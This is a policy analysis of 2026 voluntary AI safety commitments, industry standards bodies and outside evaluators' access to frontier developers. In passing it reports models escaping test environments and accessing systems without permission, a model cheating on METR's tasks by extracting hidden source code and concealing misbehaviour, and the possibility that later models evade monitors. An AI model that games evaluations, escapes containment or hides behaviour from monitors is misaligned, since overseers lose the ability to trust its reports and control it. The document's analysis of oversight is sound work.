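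*Internal controls.* Each company promises robust controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That wording closely matches the summer's incidents. The word "unintended" allows legitimate tests in which companies have models attack practice systems.

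How much this layer promises depends on how strictly one reads it. On the stricter reading, a company breaks its promise whenever one of its models enters someone else's system without permission. On the looser reading, the company has promised only to have robust controls meant to prevent this, so an escape would not necessarily be a breach. The layer also does not specify what a company must do if monitoring reveals a dangerous ability, whereas the Seoul pledge included a rule for stopping.

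A company must empower an internal team to ensure that its controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems. The duty to fix problems adds to the White House commitments of 2023, which had no such duty.

However, a control can work as intended and still not cover an activity that needs it. Before July, OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitors on much of its training and on most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on the tests from which the models escaped. A team that checked only whether the existing monitors worked could have reported no problems. To find the gap, it would also have needed to ask which activities had no monitor.

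Each company works with an independent *external auditor or evaluator* who assesses whether the same controls work as intended. The two usually do different jobs. An auditor might check the monitoring records to confirm that staff answered every alert, while an evaluator might try to get a model out of its test environment. The Accord accepts either, so a company could satisfy this layer without any outsider trying to break its containment.

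*An independent board committee* oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. This lets an auditor report to someone above the managers whose work is under review. The Accord does not define "independent". At a minimum, the word should exclude executives, which matters at a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg is both chair and chief executive.

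The companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord, or had already promised them, according to KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI's August report, for example, describes independent oversight by the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board. OpenAI may therefore have needed to do little more than send that committee additional reports.

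None of the four layers mentions red-teaming, jailbreaks or the protection of model weights. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they may take up some of these subjects again at those meetings. Until they do, the Accord adds to the 2023 commitments without replacing them.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). Before the White House released the text, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported that the agreement raised questions about enforcement.

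Experts quoted by KIOS disagree about this approach. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, sees it as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on ways to make models safer. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in how developers compete will reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the developers' decisions. Narayanan's point is a good reason not to prescribe particular safety techniques, but it does not explain why the Accord leaves open who may serve as an auditor or what an auditor must report. A government could settle both without dictating any technique. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start", and its text states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law.

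### The dates set in December

The original Accord had no firm deadlines or stated consequences for non-compliance, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set some dates. CNA and the Russian state outlet Sputnik quote the White House's statement at length, the latter in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

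| Milestone | Date | Verb | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" | The team's size and powers |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" | When the first audit takes place |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" | When the controls start working |
| Have minimum internal standards for controls in place | 31 January 2027 | "committed" | What the minimum is |
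| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" | Whether the meeting has to happen |

Some of the pledges are firmer than others, depending on the verb. A company that "committed to having in place" some standards by 31 January has broken its word if it has none on 1 February. "Agreed" is nearly as firm, although for the team and the auditor the word is CNA's and not part of its quotation from the White House. "Will aim to" is much weaker, because a company whose board committee never met could truthfully say that it had tried to arrange a meeting. Yet that meeting is the only milestone at which somebody would examine whether the company had kept its promises. Some coverage missed the difference in wording. The News International, for example, wrote that companies "must" have their committees meet by the end of January.

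The December statement also changed the Accord's promise about hacking. In September the companies were to ensure that models do not hack or access systems in "unintended" ways. In December the planned controls were to stop models from accessing systems in "unexpected" ways. The change may be careless drafting, but "unintended" is the better word. After the summer of 2026, a developer might well expect a capable model to try to escape a test, so the word "unexpected" might not cover an escape that the developer never intended.

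The order of the dates is also awkward. Companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need any standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor could help write the standards in January, but it would then be assessing a company against rules it had helped to draft. Board committees should review compliance by the day the standards are due, so some may have very little to review.

The government's own work runs on a slightly later schedule. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. It asked a council of presidential advisers for a report on AI risk in three areas, including the control and accountability of models. The 120 days end around 12 February 2027, so the companies may have to settle their minimum standards before they can read that report.

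Even so, now that parts of the Accord have dates, a company can be shown to have broken those parts. On 1 January 2027 a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, as nobody could in September, and a company without one will have missed a date it accepted. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement.

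### Six questions for the Accord

1. *Who is bound?* The six signatories. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection signed the first White House commitments in July 2023 but are not among them, nor is any developer based outside the United States, although several of those had joined the Seoul pledge. For xAI it is also unclear whose board must supply the committee. Elon Musk signed for xAI in September, while the White House listed SpaceX as the company at the December meeting.

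2. *For which models?* The Accord refers to "frontier models" and gives no test for deciding which models those are. It does reach further back than the 2023 promise to red-team major public releases, because its controls apply during training as well as deployment. That matters because OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the July incident. A company could still argue that a test of a finished, unreleased model is neither training nor deployment, but the promise about hacking does not depend on the stage a model has reached.

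3. *To do what?* Most of the Accord promises activity, such as monitoring, checking and auditing. The clause on hacking promises an outcome for containment, at least on the stricter reading. The four layers promise no disclosure to the public, since the reports go to a committee of the company's own board. The December roadmap is an exception, because the companies agreed to announce it.

4. *To what level?* The September text requires "robust" controls, and the December statement requires "minimum internal standards". Neither word comes with a measure. "Minimum" could mean a floor that all six companies share, or the lowest level that each one sets for itself, and "internal" suggests the second. One company might then require monitors on every test of every model, and another only on models it was about to release. Both would have minimum standards, but the second company's would not have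 covered the model behind the July incident. A usable minimum might require that no model above a stated level of ability can run with tools unless a monitor is watching and someone on duty can stop it.

5. *By when?* The companies have dates for hiring people, announcing a plan and writing standards. They have none for completing a first audit or for fixing a problem that an audit finds. The technical controls will get a date only if each company's roadmap contains one.

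6. *Checked by whom?* By an auditor that each company hires for itself. The Accord requires the auditor to be independent but sets no qualifications, and does not say whether an auditor may have other business with the company. An accounting firm with no experience of AI could qualify. So could a research group like METR, or a consultancy that earns far more from selling the developer's products than from auditing it. Anthropic might present Accenture as its external auditor, and nothing in the Accord would clearly rule that out. The text also leaves each company to negotiate what its auditor may see, and it does not require the auditor to report to the government or the public if the company refuses access.

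## Is there a shared industry standard yet?

There is no shared standard yet for attack-testing or protecting frontier models. The developers have a common vocabulary, published advice and a private channel for warning one another about threats, but no test that all their models must pass. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say they plan to create a body that could write one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but no law would require their competitors to join.

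### What would let two testers agree?

Suppose two laboratories test the same model for help with cyberattacks, using the same 50 harmful requests. The first attacks the public product for 20 hours, counts only complete working instructions as a failure, and obtains them for two requests. The second attacks a version without output filters for 100 hours, counts any useful hint as a failure, and obtains hints for 31 requests. The laboratories reach opposite conclusions about whether the model is safe, though neither has made a mistake.

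A standard would settle the disagreement by specifying four things. The first is what is tested, meaning the model version and the safeguards switched on. The second is the test procedure, including the attackers' skill, tools and hours and how they score answers. The third is a pass level, such as the model giving working help on no more than five of the 50 requests. The fourth is who may certify the result, because a developer's own staff might score a doubtful answer as harmless where an outsider would not.

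Even then, a talented attacker may find a jailbreak that another misses. A careful standard would therefore also specify how to handle results close to the pass threshold, for instance by having a second laboratory repeat the test.

People use the word "standard" loosely, even for documents that only give advice. Guidance gives advice that a company may follow in its own way. A technical standard sets requirements that someone can check. Certification is a qualified body's formal statement that a product or organisation meets those requirements. ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, publish both guidance and requirements for AI. ISO/IEC 23894 offers guidance on managing AI risk, while ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for AI management systems, as allAfrica explained in a report on a new AI safety centre in Eswatini. The centre wants to explore certification, but will first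 need validated assessment methods, qualified staff and suitable accreditation. Certifying a frontier model as secure would require the same things.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so it doesn't fill that gap. A developer could meet every requirement and still release a model that someone can jailbreak in ten minutes.

NIST, the US government's standards agency, is an obvious candidate to write a testing standard. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a list of the industry body's documents up to July 2026, gives some idea of NIST's progress. In September 2024 the Forum commented on a NIST document about managing the misuse of powerful models. A year later it commented on NIST's outline of a draft standard for testing and evaluation. In March 2026 it answered a request for information on the security of AI agents from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation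 (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models. Outlines and requests for information both come early in developing a standard.

Some recent documents don't attempt to set a standard. On 4 December 2026 King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon present. One principle is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). A tester could not use that principle to pass or fail a model, though a court or regulator might one day build on it.

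### What the Frontier Model Forum has produced

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI introduced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after they promised the White House to establish or join such a body. Amazon and Meta had made the same promise but did not join until 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul commitments.

By the end of July 2026, the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. Most of the titles indicate advice or classification. *What is Red Teaming?* defines the practice and describes its steps, but doesn't state how much attack a model should withstand. The Forum published *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* and *Foundational Security Practices* in July 2024, and *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* in June 2026. Eight of the 18 briefs have "early", "emerging" or "preliminary" in their titles. These words suit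 a young field and suggest that the Forum did not intend the briefs as fixed requirements.

The Forum's documents on thresholds had not produced a common rule among its six members by December 2025. If the Forum had set a shared pass level, it would belong in one of three documents published in the first half of that year: *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, or the technical report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*. Meta and Amazon are both members, but when METR compared the companies' safety frameworks that December, Meta's contained a condition for halting a model's development and Amazon's did not.

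The Forum's executive director gave Congress a more generous account of its work in June 2026. Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, credited the Forum with having "pioneered novel risk management practices and standards". He also listed faster development of cybersecurity evaluations and standards as work that could still be done. The Forum has done useful work on what to test and how, but it lets each member set its own pass level and does not certify anyone.

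Its most distinctive achievement is an agreement among all six members, announced in March 2025, to warn one another confidentially about weaknesses, threats and worrying abilities that are particular to the most advanced models. This could improve security quite quickly. For example, if Microsoft's testers discovered a jailbreak that also worked on other companies' models, those companies could repair their safeguards before an attacker found it. But because the warnings are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how often members share them or whether they fix the problems reported.

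Meserole also told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations, or about $3.5 million a year over roughly its first three years. The total is about an eighth of the reported cost of training GPT-4. It can pay for a good number of research grants, but a programme that attacked every new frontier model before release, and again after each repair, would presumably cost far more.

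In December 2026 the White House gave the Forum a larger role. The Accord's signatories, who had already promised to meet on standards, agreed to coordinate their efforts through the Forum and stressed the need for standards for auditing companies' internal controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. The two groups only partly overlap. Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord but were not among the Forum's members in June, while Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign. CNA reported that the signatories must have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, so each company will probably write its own before the Forum can agree on common ones.

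Individual developers also publish guidance, such as OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for third-party evaluations. Other developers have no duty to follow it, so it could make results comparable across the industry only if they and their evaluators chose to adopt it.

### A graded standard for model weights

The five security levels RAND published in 2024 come closer to a standard. They grade the security of model weights by the kind of attacker it would probably stop. RAND describes each kind by the people, time and money such an attacker can put into a single operation.

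| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for an easy opportunity | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Organised cybercriminals or insiders | Ten experienced professionals for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred specialists for a year, with up to $10 million |
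| 5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | A thousand experts for years, with up to $1 billion |

The scale specifically covers model weights and the systems that hold them, and a company could pass or fail each level. A customer or government can also learn more from "Level 3" than from "robust security", because Level 3 means the company expects to withstand a criminal gang but not a determined state.

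Testing whether a developer meets a level is harder. A developer could test level 3 fairly by hiring ten professionals to spend a few months trying to steal a decoy file, but nobody could stage the attack described at level 5. For the upper levels, an assessor would have to look for the protective measures RAND associates with the level and judge whether they work, and two assessors could disagree. RAND also did not appoint anyone to award the levels.

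Developers have used the scale to set targets more than to report results. The 2025 versions of Google's Frontier Safety Framework recommended protection in line with level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. OpenAI's framework requires security that meets its own "High" standard, and there is no agreed way to convert that into a RAND level. The leading companies do not publish which level they have reached. An auditor under the Accord could change this by assigning each company a level and publishing it, without revealing which defences the company uses.

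### A common measure of ability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared scale for the models themselves, based on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options each time. If it gives them a probability of one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Lower is better.

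Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman supported the idea and said he hoped the field could agree on limits.

A computer can calculate perplexity without human attackers or judges, so two testers with the same model and the same text should get the same number. But companies divide text into tokens differently, and that alone changes the result. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of one in sixteen. If the first treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, although it predicted the word no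 better. A standard would need a common text and a correction for differences in tokenization, such as measuring prediction per character.

The larger problem is that perplexity does not measure what a model can do with its knowledge. Two models with the same score might differ greatly in hacking ability after further training, which is presumably why Pachocki adds "other measurements". The proposal also leaves its most contentious parts, the limit and the milestone that would lift it, to be negotiated.

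### The planned Standards Authority

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested a more permanent solution in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reported that he wanted a US-led body to vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if needed. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the self-regulator of American stockbrokers. Hassabis wrote that the new body would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to pay for excellent technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. He gave up running Google's AI efforts in August but remains DeepMind's chair, and has said he will devote more time to policy.

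OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that grew out of this proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed people familiar with the plan, who said the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The Next Web relayed the story in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) but had not verified it independently. OpenAI has therefore confirmed the joint effort, but the details below rest on The Information's sources alone.

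The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller summary in Chinese by 李, describes how that plan failed. The White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

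A working group is now discussing four tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- certifying independent auditors and the organisations they work for

The third task addresses a weakness of every pledge since 2023. If a body defined "internal and external red-teaming" in terms of hours, attackers and pass levels, outsiders could check whether developers had kept those pledges. The fourth task would help with the Accord, which requires an external auditor but sets no qualifications for one.

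It is still undecided whether the authority should also run tests itself. CAISI already runs some, but some members of the working group doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models, and some want to add more tests to CAISI's. It is also undecided how the authority and CAISI would divide the work.

A body that only wrote standards would cost less than one that also tested models, and it could leave the attacks to competing evaluators. It would also avoid grading the companies that fund it. However, a single testing team could attack every model with the same methods and budget, which is the simplest way to make results comparable, and it could keep its test requests secret from all developers. Hassabis's remarks on funding suggest that he has a testing body in mind. If the authority does test models, its income should not depend on any one company's approval. A fixed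 levy, paid several years in advance, would protect its testers better than a fee for each test.

The choice of leaders raises similar questions. People under discussion for chief executive, chair and other posts include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI, are possible scientific advisers. Some of these people had not been approached at the time. Barnes and Christiano know the subject very well, but METR would presumably want the authority to certify it as an evaluator, and Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which is connected with one of the companies under assessment. The authority would need rules on when such advisers must stand aside.

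The authority is best regarded as a plan until the companies publish a charter and a list of members. One news aggregator has described it as formally launched, but the companies' own statements do not support this. OpenAI's announcement in September described work in progress. On 3 December, the signatories of the Accord, who include all three companies, chose to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, which would have been surprising if their new authority were already open.

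### How much like FINRA would it be?

FINRA is also a private body that the industry pays for, which makes it an attractive model for companies that cannot get a government regulator. But Congress gave it much of its power. It operates under the federal securities laws, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it.

| | FINRA | The planned authority |
|---|---|---|
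| Legal backing | Registered with the SEC, which oversees it and reviews its rules | No government oversight, according to The Information |
| Membership | The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join | Undecided |
| Penalties | Can fine members, suspend them or bar them from the industry | Not yet set out |

These three powers depend on one another. A brokerage that refuses to pay a fine can lose its membership, and without membership it generally cannot do business with the public. But if the authority fined a developer $50 million for releasing a model that had failed its tests, the developer could resign, keep the money and leave the model on sale.

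Members could give the authority some enforcement power by signing contracts that allowed it to fine them and by depositing money in advance. The contracts would bind only the developers that signed them. Large banks or government departments could add pressure by buying only certified models, so that a developer that lost its certificate would also lose sales. Neither arrangement would affect a company that stayed out and sold mainly to less cautious customers. Dario Amodei, whose company is one of the three founders, appears to accept this. On 30 November he wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

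At first the authority would not cover all the leading American developers. According to 李, the group did not expect to assess Meta or the many developers of open models in the first round, although their models could fall under its standards later if they reached a certain level of ability. The authority would set that level itself, and so would decide which of its founders' competitors were subject to its rules.

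### Safety body or cartel?

On 13 September, before the plan's details became public, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere has signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, and Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails, but he complains about who writes them and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

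David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, made a related objection to the legislation that Amodei proposed in November, calling it "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but businesses that make many small custom models cannot. The fixed costs of a private standard would also be proportionally larger for cheaper models. If certification cost a hypothetical $2 million a model, it would add less than 3% to the reported cost of training GPT-4 but double the cost of a model that a start-up trained for $2 million.

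Exempting small models would reduce that burden. But as Axios reported, safety advocates have long warned that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. It would be fairer to match the test to the harm a model could do. A start-up with a harmless model would then spend little on testing, while one with a dangerous model would have to test it properly even if it was small.

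American antitrust law does not forbid competitors from setting standards together, though it treats agreements between them with suspicion. Legal trouble usually arises when a company uses the process against a rival. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable in a case about a boiler safety code. An executive of a leading manufacturer, who sat on one of the society's committees, had helped obtain an official letter that cast doubt on a competitor's product, and his company's sales staff showed it to customers. A letter from the planned authority suggesting that a rival's AI model was unsafe could do just as much damage.

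The more an agreement restricts what companies can do, the greater the antitrust risk. A common way of counting jailbreaks leaves each company free to compete. If competitors agree to delay models, or not to cross capability limits like those Pachocki proposes, they are promising not to offer better products for a while. They may have an excellent safety reason, but such an agreement resembles the restrictions that antitrust law exists to prevent. FINRA faces less of this risk because courts have held that securities law displaces antitrust law for some conduct under the SEC's supervision. The planned authority would have no such supervisor. Meserole asked the government for clear guidance on what companies may share under existing antitrust law, even for the Forum's exchange of warnings.

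The companies' public statements partly answer Gomez. The companies first sought federal oversight, and chose self-regulation after the White House told them to settle standards among themselves. Amodei now asks for independent audits required by law, and Hassabis said at Buckingham Palace that the deeper questions about AI "cannot be left to technologists alone". It would be strange for companies that wanted only to protect their position to ask, as Amodei did, for a law letting the government block their training runs and releases. But a company can sincerely want strict rules and still write them to suit the way it already works. Cohere would have better reason to trust the authority if it gave smaller developers votes on its standards, published drafts for comment, and let developers appeal its decisions to someone the founders had not appointed.

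## What can evaluators establish with access inside a company?

Evaluators who work inside a company can check claims that outsiders cannot, such as whether the company monitored every experiment it ran. The public does not always learn what they find, because the developer usually decides what evaluators may see and can remove some of it from their reports. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had given one outside team nearly the same access as an employee. OpenAI had promised to do the same, but had agreed only to narrower projects with four organisations.

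### What each kind of access can prove

For each kind of access, the table gives one claim by a developer that an evaluator could test and one that the evaluator could not.

| Access | A claim the evaluator can test | A claim the evaluator cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | "No known jailbreak works on our product" | "Outsiders tested the model before release" |
| A pre-release model | "Outsiders tested the model before release" | "The product on sale has the same safeguards" |
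| A version without safeguards | "The model lacks the skill to carry out this attack" | "Our safeguards would stop someone from using that skill" |
| Internal records | "Our test results support our conclusion" | "We have shown you every relevant result" |
| Continuing access to staff and training | "Monitors covered every test we ran this month" | "Our next model will stay inside its test environment" |

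Anyone with an account can attack the public model, but a tester who sees only prompts and responses can't investigate why the model behaved as it did. Finding out why requires techniques for looking inside the model, as *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues.

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of o3 received early checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, as well as the final candidates for release. Testing an early checkpoint gives testers more time but reveals less about what customers will get. Some developers have given outside testers more than 20 working days before a release, and others less than a week or no time at all. Even in a long test, the version tested may not match the product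 on sale, as AISI found with GPT-5.5.

To measure a model's ability, testers need a version that does not refuse requests. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR received both the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

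METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and at more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When it excluded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR therefore still depended on the company's own data, even with access to a less guarded model.

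Internal records let an evaluator trace how a company got from its test results to a published conclusion. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, the evidence ranged from capability tests to trials on models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. A reviewer can judge whether such evidence supports the report, but might never learn of a bad result that the company deliberately withheld.

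Continuing access makes that kind of omission harder to hide, since the evaluator can ask the people who ran the tests. It also lets evaluators examine events that tests of a finished model can't reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model may do damage while a company uses it internally, and that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures. For example, even a perfect examination of OpenAI's next product would have missed the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved.

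Another reason to give evaluators continued access is that it could help explain why a later model appears to misbehave less. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. It was somewhat reassured by this, because a company that catches and reports crude misbehaviour would probably notice something worse. If a later model misbehaves less, though, it may have improved, or it may have learned to evade the company's monitors. METR wrote that traditional testing before release cannot determine which, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

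### What do government testers add?

In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreement with Microsoft gives the government a way to work with a developer that did not sign the White House Accord.

CAISI counts more than 40 evaluations but has published very little about them. The public cannot tell from that count which models CAISI tested, for how long, with which safeguards switched on, or whether the developers fixed anything afterwards. A developer could truthfully announce that the government had tested its model even if the results had alarmed the testers.

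Some of this secrecy is sensible. Government testers may draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking, and a detailed account of what worked could help an attacker. But CAISI could publish each model's name, how long it tested the model and whether it found a serious problem, without explaining how to cause one.

The UK's AISI discloses more, including how long it took to jailbreak GPT-5.5 and that it could not confirm the repair. But its access depends on developers' cooperation, as the delays after the Bletchley Park promise showed. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the American and British institutes both tested its models, so a developer can have two governments examine the same release.

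A government laboratory may have better attackers than a small non-profit, and it does not need the developer's money. But it still sees only what the developer sends, so it would not have found the agents' message board either.

### METR agreed with Anthropic but not with its evidence

In May 2026, METR published a review of the section on models that automate research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, using additional material that Anthropic had not made public. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field.

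Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions offered too few gradations, and their framing was flawed. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. People may sincerely believe that a model could or could not replace a colleague and still be wrong.

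METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one when summarising the results. This kind of mistake always makes the model look less capable. It would hardly matter in a large survey, but in a hypothetical survey of ten people it would move the result by ten percentage points.

A separate objection was that Anthropic's argument did not deal adequately with the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. If a model could not replace a research team but let the team do two years' work in one, stronger models would arrive sooner than the company's safeguards had allowed for. An argument that full automation is far off would then be correct but miss much of the danger.

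METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because its own tests had found the model incapable of research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

This verdict offers customers some reassurance about Opus 4.6. It is also a reason to be more careful about trusting Anthropic's next risk report, because the company reached the right answer by an inadequate method and might not be as lucky with a more capable model.

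The conclusion depended on the lack of public reports, which is some evidence when many people have been using a model for months but almost no evidence when only the developer's staff can use it. The review appeared on 8 May, well after Opus 4.6 had gone on sale, so METR had evidence that anyone deciding whether to release a model or train it further would lack.

METR handled Anthropic's corrections well. Anthropic planned to update its report, and METR published a second review to match the expected changes but recommended that readers refer to its original review. This prevented Anthropic from fixing its argument and then presenting the review as approval of the original report. METR also asked for a larger sample in future surveys and for evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

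Something similar happened with a later risk report. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, wrote in summary that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

### When a company can approve the evaluation

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with an unusual warning about its independence. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams required the right to review and approve the text. According to METR, the two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and not judge the conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review.

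OpenAI could legally have blocked METR from publishing any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could still publish anything that depended only on public facts, but an evaluator without special access would have had those facts too. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

This arrangement makes favourable reports less informative. If ten evaluators examine ten models under such terms, find serious problems in three, and the developers block those three reports, the public sees seven favourable reports that are all honest but together give a misleading picture of the ten models. There is no evidence that OpenAI blocked anything in METR's case, but readers could not have ruled it out from the published report alone and had to trust METR's account.

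METR defended the basic idea of a review, arguing that a developer will share more technical detail if it can check that a report does not accidentally reveal it. This is a reasonable argument, but it only requires a right to remove particular facts, not a right to approve the whole text.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report that included non-public information only with the companies' approval. It examined companies rather than single products, and designed the exercise to recur periodically instead of waiting for a release, which suits a risk that begins during development.

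### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Their access was roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remain off limits.

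METR is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is currently in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. Those in the highest tier also get access like an employee's, and their rights to publish are similar to the middle tier's.

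Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's promise that METR may describe these redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover. This is a clear advance on the terms for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could tell the public if Anthropic removed the main evidence for an alarming finding.

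The terms apparently improved during negotiations. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October, the day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they disclose redactions and limits on access.

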